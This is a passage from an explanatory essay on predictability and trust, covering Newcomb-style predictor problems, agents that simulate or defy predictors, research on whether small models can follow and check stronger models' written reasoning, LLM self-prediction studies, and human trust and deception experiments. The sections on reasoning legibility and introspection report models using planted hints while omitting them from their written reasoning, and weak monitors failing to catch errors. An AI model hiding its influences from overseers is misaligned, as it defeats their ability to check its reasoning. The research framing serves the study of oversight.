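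Random choice is another obstacle. Suppose a program takes one box with probability 0.8 and draws new random numbers every time it runs. A predictor that runs it once will see one-boxing 80 percent of the time, whatever the program chooses in the real run, so *h1* = 0.8, *h2* = 0.2 and *J* = 0. Even after a thousand trial runs, the predictor would know only the program's odds. To foresee the next choice, it needs the random bits that the real run will use, unless the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same choice. Language models normally pick each word at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely word, so a copy with the same prompt should give the same answer, although tiny rounding differences between computers can occasionally change the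 pick when two words are almost equally likely.

The predictor also needs enough computing time to run the program to the end.

A simulation is a reliable guide to the subject's choice only if the subject then runs the same code. The two sides can compare cryptographic fingerprints of their copies, which are short strings that almost certainly change if any character of the code does. Matching fingerprints show that the copies are the same, but not that the subject's machine is running that code. A third party trusted by both sides could close this gap by holding the code, running it once for the predictor and running it again to make the choice. Some processors can also sign a statement of which program they have loaded, but both sides then have to trust the manufacturer.

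The subject also needs assurance that the predictor ran this program and not an earlier draft, gave it the right inputs, let it finish and then acted on the result. If the third party fills the box according to the trial run, the subject no longer has to trust the predictor on any of these points.

### When the subject can compute the prediction

Having more computing power than the predictor can leave the subject worse off. In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a problem that shows this, building on versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai and others had discussed. Vladimir Slepnev posted it on Less Wrong in 2011 as "agent simulates predictor". The predictor is too slow to run the subject, so it relies on a general understanding of the subject's decision-making and computing power. The subject follows updateless decision theory, which normally recommends taking one box, and is fast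 enough to run the predictor from start to finish.

The subject runs the predictor and learns what it predicted. The prediction is then fixed, whichever choice the subject considers, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better and the subject takes both. The predictor can work this out without running the subject, so it leaves the opaque box empty. Each has predicted the other correctly, and the subject gets $1,000. A subject that the predictor could recognise as a one-boxer would have got $1,000,000.

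The subject has a *J* of zero, like the graduate student who could work out what Cassandra had predicted. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) finds a similar limit for an agent, Alice, who is uncertain about her own decision system and faces a predictor that has all her data and possibly more. The paper calls a decision counterfactually optimal if no other decision would have turned out better. If Alice doesn't believe that the predictor knows more about her decision system than she does, taking both boxes is the only counterfactually optimal decision.

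Drescher's problem is consistent, because the predictor expects two-boxing and is right. Some readers thought it contradicted itself, since the predictor is supposed to be accurate but its output doesn't seem to depend on the subject's choice. A better objection is that the outcome no longer depends only on the subject's choice. Two subjects that make the same choice can get different amounts because one is easier to reason about.

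In a variant with a time limit, the predictor runs the subject for *N* steps, say one million. If the subject hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes that the subject will take both boxes.

| Steps the subject takes | Its choice | Prediction | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | Both | Both | $1,000 |
| 2,000,000 | One box | Both | $0 |
| 2,000,000 | Both | Both | $1,000 |

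A subject that is still thinking after a million steps should take both boxes, because the opaque box is certain to be empty. To win the million dollars, it has to decide early, and with little computation, to take only the opaque box. It can be arbitrarily powerful, provided it doesn't use that power before deciding.

A program written for this one problem can easily decide early, but a general-purpose program first has to discover that deciding early earns more. Suppose it searches all possible proofs, shortest first, for one that shows what each choice would earn. Any such proof has to contain a description of *N*. If *N* has no description shorter than its own digits, the proof is at least log₂*N* bits long, and there are about *N* strings of that length to try. The search then takes more than *N* steps, and the predictor gives up before it ends. The program can succeed if *N* is enormous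 but has a short description, such as 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, and the program can reason about its own running time.

### Making the predictor wrong

A powerful subject could also simulate the predictor in order to defy it. The subject runs the predictor, sees what it concludes and does the opposite, which the forum contributor Vladimir_Nesov (2012) calls a diagonal step in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*. This always works if the subject can finish the simulation before it has to choose and if the predictor always reaches a conclusion. But a predictor that announces only what it can prove may not find a proof, and so may not reach a conclusion.

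In Newcomb's problem, a subject gains little by always doing the opposite of what was predicted. If the predictor expects one-boxing, the subject takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, but if it expects two-boxing, the subject takes only the empty box and gets nothing. A predictor that expects this can leave the box empty, and the subject then gets $1,000 less than an ordinary two-boxer.

Vladimir_Nesov found a more constructive use for the diagonal step. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if it can prove that the subject will take one box. The subject adopts the rule that it will take both boxes if its first *M* steps of reasoning show that the box is full. Taking both would contradict the predictor's proof, so if the subject and the predictor reason correctly, the subject won't learn the prediction during those steps. It may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor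 will have predicted one box, which is all it needs to choose one box.

Wei Dai objected that a subject searching through all proofs up to some length would eventually find one that traces the predictor's run and shows its output. Vladimir_Nesov replied that the subject would stop long before then, as soon as it had proved the conditional statement. He had not proved that the subject and the predictor would arrive at one-boxing and a full box, and listed this as an open problem. Dai also asked how the subject would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Vladimir_Nesov suggested that it might do so for all kinds of facts, as long as it could still predict them conditionally on its own choice.

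### Kosoy and Demski on learning to be predictable

Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski, who both work on the theory of learning agents, debated whether such an agent would solve Drescher's problem. Demski asked what would happen if the agent repeatedly met a much slower predictor. Kosoy answered that this depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will discover that one-boxing for long enough leads to full boxes, and will take one box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores what the agent does, the agent will end up taking both.

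Demski then supposed that the meetings were so far apart that the agent cared little about the next one. For example, suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, and the agent values a dollar at the next meeting at δ dollars now. One-boxing today costs *K* and is worth δ*M*, so with *K* = $1 and *M* = $3 the agent takes both boxes whenever δ is below 1/3. Yet it would like to be an agent that reliably one-boxes, and it would bind itself to one-box at the next meeting if it could. Demski saw this as a defect in the agent's reasoning. Kosoy thought the agent was getting what it preferred, since it cared more about today. She added that agents that start out ignorant have to value the future highly anyway, or they would have no time to learn.

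**Is the first prediction right?** Kosoy's defence of two-boxing works if the predictor's first guess is fixed, and Demski accepted this. But he imagined a case where both sides could think before the first meeting and the predictor had the agent's source code. The predictor might be a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will do, and improves them as it computes. It could learn from similar but smaller problems and predict the agent correctly the first time. An agent disposed to take one box would then earn more from the first round, however little it cared about the future.

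Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the first prediction would be right. It would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another. But then it would also learn that one-boxing is followed by a full box, so an ordinary learning agent would one-box without any special theory. Nozick's subject has roughly this experience, because the predictor has already correctly predicted the subject's choices in other situations.

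Demski also considered an agent that knows it is facing its last problem of this kind. It has no future rewards to protect, so it will take both boxes, and even a weak predictor can foresee that. Knowing that the last round is lost weakens the agent's reason to take one box in the round before, and this effect can spread back through many rounds.

Kosoy doubted that a predictor could accurately predict a much more powerful agent, since the agent could always simulate the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicted. Demski replied that the agent could do this but had no reason to, so the predictor had no reason to expect it. He proposed treating a decision as a process that takes time. If the agent settles on one box early in its deliberation, a slow predictor can see this, and the agent can use the rest of its time for other calculations. The agent could learn to decide early by practising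 on small, randomly chosen problems of the same type before facing the real one.

Kosoy called this "sort of reasonable" and described how a learning agent might do it, using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the other player is the predictor.

1. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's code, its current memory and any random bits it will use.
2. The predictor tries to simulate the agent's move. It succeeds if the agent runs no program during the round that is too expensive for the predictor to run as well.
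3. If the simulation fails, the prediction may be wrong. Kosoy's example is a predictor that then assumes defection.
4. The predictor cooperates if it expects cooperation and defects if it expects defection.
5. From experience, the agent can learn the rule "if I run no expensive programs and I cooperate, the predictor will cooperate".

Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives 0, and a lone cooperator loses 1. Following the rule earns the agent 2 per round. If it defects after a short computation, both players defect and it earns 0. If it runs programs that take a lot of compute, the predictor defects and the agent earns at most 0. The agent therefore settles on using little compute and cooperating. This assumes that it cannot exploit the predictor, for instance by using a long calculation to defect while the predictor still cooperates.

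The rule in step 5 doesn't cover what happens when the agent runs programs that take a lot of computation, but it is sufficient because it guarantees a payoff of 2. If the agent can observe its own memory, it may also learn exactly how the predictor's move depends on the agent's state. This more detailed rule doesn't specify which state the agent will be in, so it guarantees only the payoff of mutual defection and doesn't change what the agent does.

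To learn the rule in step 5, the agent must allow that running a program can, by itself, affect the world. Most models of learning leave out this possibility. Kosoy thought including it was realistic but had a drawback, and suggested an initial bias towards hypotheses in which computation has few side effects. She also noted that the agent would find it harder to learn about a predictor that responds only to the agent's probability of cooperating, the kind that Bell and colleagues' learners failed to learn about.

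**Is the problem fair?** Kosoy had never been convinced that the purely logical version of Drescher's problem was a fair test. She joked about a "predictor" whose program simply defects, with a code comment that reads, "I am defecting only because I know you will defect." No agent can do well against it, so the agent isn't to blame. Weakening a predictor far enough produces something like this. Demski agreed that a predictor can be too weak for the agent to care about, and he was willing to drop the purely logical version as a requirement in favour of versions in which the agent learns. He still thought the analogy between the logical and learning versions was worth attention.

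The joke program defects against every agent, whereas Drescher's predictor would have filled the box for an agent with a different decision procedure. Drescher's subject can therefore gain by being a different kind of agent, although it cannot gain by choosing differently after running the predictor. Whether this is fair depends on whether a decision theory should be judged on how an agent thinks as well as on what it chooses. A theory that ignores thinking time leaves out something real, because a person dealing with a slower counterparty can at least expect the counterparty to run out of time.

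### Reasoning that the other side can prove sound

A subject may also distrust a prediction because it cannot verify the reasoning behind it. Logicians study a precise form of this problem. A formal theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC is a much stronger set for set theory. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that ZFC is. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, neither can prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

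Suppose first that the subject reasons in ZFC and the predictor in Peano arithmetic. The predictor has plenty of time and fills the box if it proves that the subject will take one box. The subject can quickly prove that anything the predictor proves about it is true. The subject also knows that its own deliberation will end, so a proof in Peano arithmetic can establish its choice by listing every step. It concludes that the predictor will prove "one box" exactly when the subject takes one box. The subject can therefore prove that one-boxing earns $1,000,000, and it takes one box because it finds no proof of anything better.

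If the theories are swapped and the subject has more time than the predictor, the subject reasons in Peano arithmetic and cannot prove that the predictor's conclusions are true. But it can trace the predictor's whole search and see how it ends. Whatever it finds, it can then prove that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can prove in advance that the subject will do this, so it leaves the box empty. The subject ends up with $1,000 when it could have had a million, though one could argue that it is right to take both boxes, since it cannot prove that the predictor is correct.

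One proposed remedy is that the predictor use only a weaker theory, which the subject can prove sound. The predictor loses little, because running a program and concluding that it will produce the same output next time takes very little logic. The subject can then prove that the prediction will be correct without knowing what it is, so it can take one box for the usual reason.

The subject still has to verify that the predictor has restricted itself. Under the proposal, the predictor should make this decision early, so that the subject can run the predictor up to that point and stop. The subject therefore needs the predictor's actual code, which raises the problem of fingerprints and trusted machines again, with the roles reversed. The proposal also assumes that the predictor wants the subject to take one box. One reader asked how an agent would know that the other party's reasoning was weak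 enough to make a restriction worthwhile.

A subject that reasons with probabilities may not need any of this, because it could consider the predictor's reasoning very likely to be sound. If it wrongly doubts the predictor, it will do badly, but expecting it to do well would mean expecting good results from false beliefs.

The same method lets an agent leave notes for its successors. Suppose theories are numbered so that each can prove the lower-numbered ones sound. An agent that wants to prove that the successor it designs reasons soundly must give the successor a lower-numbered theory than its own. If an agent with theory 10 uses only theory 0 to check a fact about numbers, it can label the note "0", and a successor with theory 3 can accept the fact without proving it again. The successor cannot accept a note claiming that theory 3 is sound, because that note needs a label above 3.

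### Can weaker models follow stronger ones?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In principle, a weaker model could read this reasoning and predict the answer. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this on 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 openly available models, using problems from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic questions of a law school admission test. The researchers cut each piece off at various points and asked two much smaller models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to continue the reasoning and answer. The original model's "transfer" score is the small models' average accuracy over all the cut-off points.

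More accurate models tended to have somewhat lower transfer scores (rank correlation −0.39, on a scale from −1 to 1). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh of 12. But the next most accurate models outside its family, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, came first and third, so a strong model isn't necessarily hard to follow. Those two wrote at length, and longer reasoning tended to transfer better. The ranking stayed similar after the researchers corrected for length (rank correlation 0.73 with the original), so length doesn't explain all the differences between models.

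These scores cover only problems that all the strong models answered correctly, so a small model that matched a strong model's answer may have solved the problem itself instead of following the reasoning. A second test partly avoids this difficulty by asking small models to judge whether a complete piece of reasoning was correct. Some of the faulty reasoning contained an error planted by another model, and some came from problems that most of the strong models had failed. The table gives the results for mathematics. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the errors the small model caught with how often it was right when it flagged one.

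| Strong model | Accuracy on all problems | Transfer rank | F1, planted errors | F1, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

In mathematics, when the small models flagged an error, they were more often right if the model they were judging had a high transfer score. With Phi-3-Mini as judge, the rank correlation was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones, though correcting for length reduced the second figure to 0.48. On the law school questions, models with high transfer scores drew fewer false alarms, but the judge didn't catch more of their errors. In science, the relationship disappeared after the correction for length. Roytburg and colleagues think the small models lacked the scientific knowledge to check the facts. Written reasoning helps a weaker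 reader only if that reader can verify each step.

The study covers only 12 models. Its results are correlations, so they don't show that making reasoning easier to continue would also make it easier to check. It leaves out proprietary models, whose makers release only summaries of the reasoning. A counterparty that sees only such a summary sees less of the reasoning than these small models did.

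### Do language models know what they will do?

A subject could also try to help the predictor by describing its own policy. This helps only if the subject knows something about its future choices that an outsider with the same information would miss. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) and *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) discuss this standard, which requires a model to predict itself better than another model can.

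Some experiments suggest that models can meet it. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and these models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes another experiment, in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for each option's attributes. In a separate session, so that they couldn't infer the answer from their earlier choices, the models reported how much weight they gave each attribute. The reports correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Untrained models' guesses correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people prefer doesn't explain the result. But training may have stored a fact such as "I care most about price", which a model could recite without observing how it decides.

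Other researchers attribute the advantage to similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one group's finding that models predict other models better the more alike they are, and that a model has no further advantage in predicting itself. If so, a closely related model would predict a model nearly as well as that model predicts itself. The paper also reports that when two decision rules fitted a situation equally well, models predicted which one they would use only slightly better than chance.

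*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own rates on a set of behavioural tests and compared the predictions with what the models did.

| Who predicts, and from what | Correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from an abstract description of the test | 0.04 |
| The model, from its own measured history | 0.19 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
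| Another model (Claude Sonnet 4), from the same history | 0.28 |

The outside model beat the models' own predictions from the same history by about 0.10 (interval 0.02 to 0.19). Models also did no better reading their own history than reading another model's. Even with the exact questions, they captured less than a third of the correlation that measurement noise allowed. A predictor that can run the model on those questions therefore has little reason to ask it to forecast its answers.

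Asking a model to forecast the result of its own long deliberation is closer to Drescher's problem, because a small computation has to predict the result of a large one. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads an ethical dilemma and, without working through it, predicts the probabilities it would give to each action after reasoning step by step. The model also gives its immediate answer. Without that comparison, a model could report its first impression as its forecast, and this would look like self-knowledge whenever reasoning didn't change its answer.

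Models' explanations of their behaviour may be more useful than their forecasts of it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave predictor models either a model's own explanations or explanations written by models from other families, which had seen only its inputs and outputs. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the outside explainers were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, the only non-reasoning models in the test, also showed the advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers the evidence for privileged access mixed. It also reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. A predictor that relied on reasoning that omitted the hint would not know that removing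 the hint could change the model's choice.

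## What can others learn from an agent's manner and past conduct?

Anyone who wants to predict a person has to go by how that person looks and talks and what they have done before, because people have no source code to inspect. This is weaker evidence than a simulation, but it can be enough to make trustworthiness worthwhile.

### Gauthier's condition

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A straightforward maximiser does whatever serves it best given what it expects of others, so it always defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it takes to be another constrained maximiser and defects against everyone else. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it brings the highest utility one can practically get from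 dealing with similar people. Second, once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

The first step works only if other people can see the disposition. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not with certainty. McClennen (2009) notes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that Gauthier claimed the disposition is rational only under certain conditions, one of which concerns how accurately people read each other.

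Set the payoff for defecting against a cooperator at 1 and the payoff for cooperating with a defector at 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player *u″* and mutual defection gives each *u′*, with 0 < *u′* < *u″* < 1. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for its own kind and gets exploited. In every other meeting both players defect. The expected payoffs are

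constrained: *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*
straightforward: *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

The constrained disposition is better when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*)).

The first term on the right compares what a defector gains by exploiting someone with what two cooperators gain by recognising each other. The second reflects the loss from being exploited, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer. With *u′* = 1/3, *u″* = 2/3 and *r* = 1/2, the terms are 2 and 1, so constrained maximisers must recognise each other more than three times as often as they get fooled. With the same payoffs, that ratio must exceed 11 if one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, and about 2.1 if nine in ten are.

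Gauthier's calculation leaves out the case in which one constrained maximiser recognises another and cooperates, but the other fails to recognise it and defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) extends the argument to include this accidental exploitation. Suppose that each player reads the other independently, correctly identifying constrained maximisers with probability *h1* and straightforward ones with probability *h2*. With the payoffs above and *r* = 1/2, the condition becomes *h1*/(1 − *h2*) > 3. If *h1* and *h2* are equal, they must exceed 75 percent.

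As in Brams and Kilgour's game 46, a higher *J* isn't always better. Hit rates of 0.6 for constrained maximisers and 0.85 for straightforward ones give a *J* of 0.45 and a ratio of 4, which is enough. Changing the rates to 0.95 and 0.6 raises *J* to 0.55 but lowers the ratio to about 2.4, which is too low.

Franssen also objects that the argument may apply only to a single actor who joins a population whose members follow fixed rules and are not themselves rational. The formula treats *r* as given, but if everybody chooses a disposition, *r* depends on their choices. Suppose the ratio *p*/*q* is 5. Constrained maximisers then do better than straightforward maximisers if they make up more than a quarter of the population, and worse if they make up less. In a society of straightforward maximisers, nobody would therefore have a reason to change, even though everyone would be better off if they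 all did.

### Looking trustworthy and being trustworthy

A person who could look like a constrained maximiser and still defect would do better than either of Gauthier's types. His argument therefore works only if there is some reason why people who look like constrained maximisers tend to be what they seem.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions commit people to acts that don't serve their immediate interests. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating keeps a bargain even when nobody would find out. Emotions also show in a blush, a tone of voice, or facial muscles that few people can move at will. Frank compared these signs to a toad's croak, which rivals can use to judge the toad's size because a small toad cannot produce a deep croak. If the signs of sympathy and guilt are similarly hard to produce on purpose, the easiest way to look trustworthy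 is to have the feelings.

But some people are good actors, and the signal becomes less useful as more untrustworthy people learn to produce it. Suppose that half the population is trustworthy and that nine in ten trustworthy people show the signal. If only one in ten untrustworthy people shows it, a stranger who shows it is trustworthy with probability 0.9. If three in ten do, the probability falls to 0.75, and with Gauthier's payoffs being trustworthy is no longer advantageous, because *h1*/(1 − *h2*) has dropped to 3. If nine in ten do, the signal carries no information.

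How many people learn to fake the sign depends on how much they gain by faking it and how much effort it takes. With the same payoffs, a faker gains 2/3 from each constrained maximiser it fools. When half the population are constrained maximisers, a perfect disguise is worth at most 1/3 per meeting, and anyone for whom the effort outweighs that gain will not bother. When nine in ten are, the disguise is worth up to 0.6. Faking is therefore more tempting when trustworthy people are more common, and a sign that was not worth faking may become worth faking as their share of the population grows.

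### Players who think that they show

People's willingness to cooperate may depend more on how readable they believe they are than on how readable they actually are. In 2013, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass proposed a theory of translucent players, who believe that if they switch strategies, the other players may notice and respond. Standard game theory assumes instead that the others would carry on as before. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2018) uses this idea to explain why people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again.

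Their player intends to cooperate and considers whether to defect instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player *b*, the player believes that the other will cooperate with probability β. It also believes that if it switched to defecting, the other would notice with probability α and defect too. If the player cooperates, it expects

β(*b* − *c*) − (1 − β)*c* = β*b* − *c*.

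If it switches, the chance that the other cooperates falls from β to (1 − α)β, so it expects (1 − α)β*b*. Cooperating is at least as good when

αβ*b* ≥ *c*.

The product αβ must be at least 0.1 when *b* is ten times *c*, and at least 0.5 when *b* is twice *c*. In the second case, a player who thinks the other is 80 percent likely to cooperate must put its own chance of being caught at 62.5 percent or more.

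The product αβ is how much the player's choice changes the chance that the other player cooperates. It corresponds to *J* in Newcomb's problem, with *c* as the sure amount and *b* as the prize. But a causal reasoner can accept the argument here, because the other player can still react to the switch, unlike Newcomb's predictor.

Capraro and Halpern compare the model with six regularities from experiments on four games. In the Public Goods game, *N* players each have a dollar, and each dollar contributed pays every player ρ dollars, where ρ is less than 1. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical lost property. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays an equal penalty. In Bertrand Competition, firms set a price between a floor *L* and a maximum *H*, and only the firm with the lowest price makes a sale.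 Cooperating in these games means contributing the whole dollar, claiming the maximum or charging *H*.

| Game | What raises or lowers cooperation in experiments | What the model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Rises with the benefit, falls with the cost | αβ*b* ≥ *c* |
| Public Goods | Rises with ρ and with the number of players | αβρ(*N* − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Falls as the bonus and penalty grow | More confidence in the partner or in detection as they grow |
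| Bertrand Competition | Falls with more firms and with a higher floor | At the least, β^(*N* − 1) ≥ *L*/*H* |

In the Public Goods game with ρ = 0.5, αβ must be at least 1/3 for cooperation to be rational with four players, but only 1/9 with ten, because a player who holds back risks losing the contributions of everyone who notices. In Bertrand Competition, cooperation gets harder as the number of firms grows, because a single firm that cuts its price ruins the deal for all. If each rival cooperates with probability 0.7 and the maximum price is 100, a price floor of 10 rules out rational cooperation among eight or more firms, and a floor of 30 rules it out among five or more. To turn these conditions into predictions about populations, Capraro and Halpern assume that many people are translucent players and that their values of α and β vary widely.

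Translucency fits the six regularities well, but it isn't the only theory that does. An earlier version of the paper, *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016), notes that a model by the economists Charness and Rabin also fits all six. In that model, people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off. Other theories do worse. One popular model of noisy choice never predicts more than 50 percent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but close to 80 percent of people cooperated in experiments where *b* was ten times *c*.

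The psychologists Shafir and Tversky, who also ran the Newcomb experiment with 250 points, found better evidence for translucency. About 90 percent of their participants defected in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they knew the other player's choice, and 63 percent when they did not. A translucent player should defect when they know the other player's choice, because the other player has already chosen and can't react to anything they notice. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an evidential reasoner would also be more willing to cooperate when the other player's choice is unknown.

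Capraro and Halpern suggest that the theory can apply even to anonymous games on computers, where nobody can see signs of guilt, because people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others often do notice them. They cite findings that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and that pictures of watching eyes make people more generous. Nobody had measured α itself, however, and they call for experiments to find out whether people hold such a belief and how strong it is. A habitual cooperator that overestimates α might never correct the error, since it would have to defect to learn how seldom anyone notices.

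### How well do people read one another?

If people are as readable as Frank supposed, strangers should be able to predict each other's choices after a short conversation. Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested this in *The evolution of one-shot cooperation* (1993). Small groups of strangers talked for about half an hour, knowing that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their predictions of each other's choices were better than chance. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar studies and pools them with all the known replications. It confirms that people can predict such choices after a brief meeting, even when their partners have a reason to deceive them. Most participants in the original experiment cooperated, so the share of correct predictions is weak evidence about *J*.

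Larger sums were at stake in the television show *Golden Balls*, which ran in Britain from 2007 to 2009. In its final round, two contestants talked for about 20 seconds and then each secretly chose "split" or "steal". If both chose to split, they shared a jackpot that averaged more than £13,000. If only one stole, that contestant took it all, and if both stole, neither got anything. Contestants almost always said they would split, but 46 percent of them stole.

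In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023) showed viewers clips of these conversations and paid them for accurate predictions. They also trained an algorithm on 302 contestants, using measurements of their faces, voices and words and facts such as their age and the size of the prize, and tested it on 128 others. For comparison, the table includes a rule that makes the same prediction for everyone. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen stealer was rated more likely to steal than a randomly chosen splitter; guessing would score 0.5.

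| Predictor | Correct predictions | Chance of ranking a stealer above a splitter |
|---|---|---|
| "Split" for everyone | about 54% | 0.50 |
| Viewers | 54.1% | 0.54 |
| Viewers who learned the result after each clip | 51.8% | 0.52 |
| Algorithm | 65.6% | 0.71 |

The viewers predicted correctly no more often than someone who trusted every contestant would have. Their ratings contained a little information, but feedback didn't help them use it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy don't give separate hit rates for splitters and stealers in these results, but contestants split and stole almost equally often, so *J* can only fall within a narrow range. If the contestants in the test stole as often as the rest, the algorithm's *J* was between about 0.25 and 0.36. The viewers' *J* was below 0.1 if they recognised at least half of the splitters.

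Neither the algorithm nor the viewers would predict accurately enough to make an honest contestant better off. Suppose a contestant's partner splits when they expect the contestant to split, and steals otherwise. If the partner correctly predicts a split with probability *h1* and a steal with probability *h2*, splitting wins half the jackpot with probability *h1*, and stealing wins all of it with probability 1 − *h2*. If the two probabilities are equal, they must exceed 2/3 for splitting to win more on average. The algorithm comes close at 65.6 percent, but the viewers are far below.

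Some of the algorithm's success also came from clues unrelated to manner. Age and the size of the prize were two of the most important, since older contestants stole less often and larger prizes tempted more people to steal. Contestants know their own age and the prize, so for them *J* would be lower than the algorithm's record suggests. Among the clues from the conversation itself, contestants who made an explicit and unconditional promise to split were less likely to steal. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite an earlier study in which contestants who made statements they could later pass off as true were more likely to steal. Both findings suggest that some people dislike telling an outright lie, so the wording of a promise gives a listener some evidence of what the speaker will do.

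Frank's theory emphasises faces, but viewers who watched muted clips scored 0.49 on the ranking measure, no better than guessing. This is evidence against the idea that people can spot a cheat by looking. It is less relevant to Frank's own experiment, because the viewers saw strangers for about 20 seconds and couldn't ask them anything, while Frank's participants could question each other for half an hour.

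A contestant also could not tell which viewers were good judges by how confident they were. Viewers estimated on average that they had been right 56.4 percent of the time, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their accuracy.

In a second experiment, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy told some viewers when the algorithm considered a contestant very likely to split or steal. Three out of four of these flags were correct. When a contestant was flagged as a likely stealer, viewers who weren't shown the flag were right 40.7 percent of the time, compared with 60.9 percent for those who saw it before the clip and 46.9 percent for those who saw it afterwards. People who had already formed an impression mostly stuck to it, so giving observers an accurate prediction doesn't ensure that they will use it.

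Manner can also reveal a choice in Newcomb's problem. Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, recorded how participants moved a computer mouse while reading about the problem and choosing. From these movements, the researchers predicted 73 percent of the choices in advance. They don't report how many people took one box, so *J* is unknown. If half did, *J* was 0.46, but if 73 percent did, it could have been zero. Even a *J* of 0.46 might fall if participants knew about the tracking, because they could move the mouse deceptively.

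### What a record of conduct can establish

An observer who has seen an agent's past conduct can rely less on its manner. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), Fudenberg and Levine studied an agent that deals with a long series of observers, each of whom knows everything it has done so far. The observers start with a small probability μ that the agent is committed to performing a particular act, such as serving good food, every time. If the agent does perform it every time, for whatever reason, how often can observers fail to expect it?

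Call an observer doubtful if it gives the act a probability of π or less. A committed agent was certain to perform the act, so by Bayes' rule each performance in front of a doubtful observer multiplies the probability of commitment by at least 1/π. After *k* such occasions it is at least μ/π*ᵏ*. Since it can't exceed 1,

*k* ≤ ln μ / ln π.

With μ = 1 percent and π = 1/2, the bound is 6.6, so there can be at most six such occasions. Each one at least doubles the probability, so six raise it from 1 percent to at least 64 percent, and observers must then consider the act more likely than not.

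| Initial probability of commitment | Most occasions on which observers give the act 1/2 or less | Most on which they give it 0.9 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 21 |
| 1% | 6 | 43 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 65 |

A patient agent can accept this. Suppose cooking a meal well costs a restaurant an extra $1, and guests who think a good meal is more likely than not spend enough extra to raise its profit by $3. If guests start with a probability μ of 1 percent that the restaurant is committed to cooking well, it loses at most $6 on sceptical guests and earns $2 on each of the others. Over 100 guests, it makes at least $182. If observers are certain at the start that nobody is committed, μ is zero and there is no such bound.

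The bound also holds only if observers see what the agent does when they doubt it. If sceptical guests stayed away, they would never see the restaurant serve a good meal.

A long record does not show why the agent behaved well. A restaurant owner who cares about food and one who cares only about future profits have the same record and earn the same trust, but they may behave differently on the day before the restaurant closes for good. Observers may therefore find it easy to predict an agent's next act from its record, yet learn very little about how it will behave when it has no future dealings to protect.

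### When observers see only a few acts

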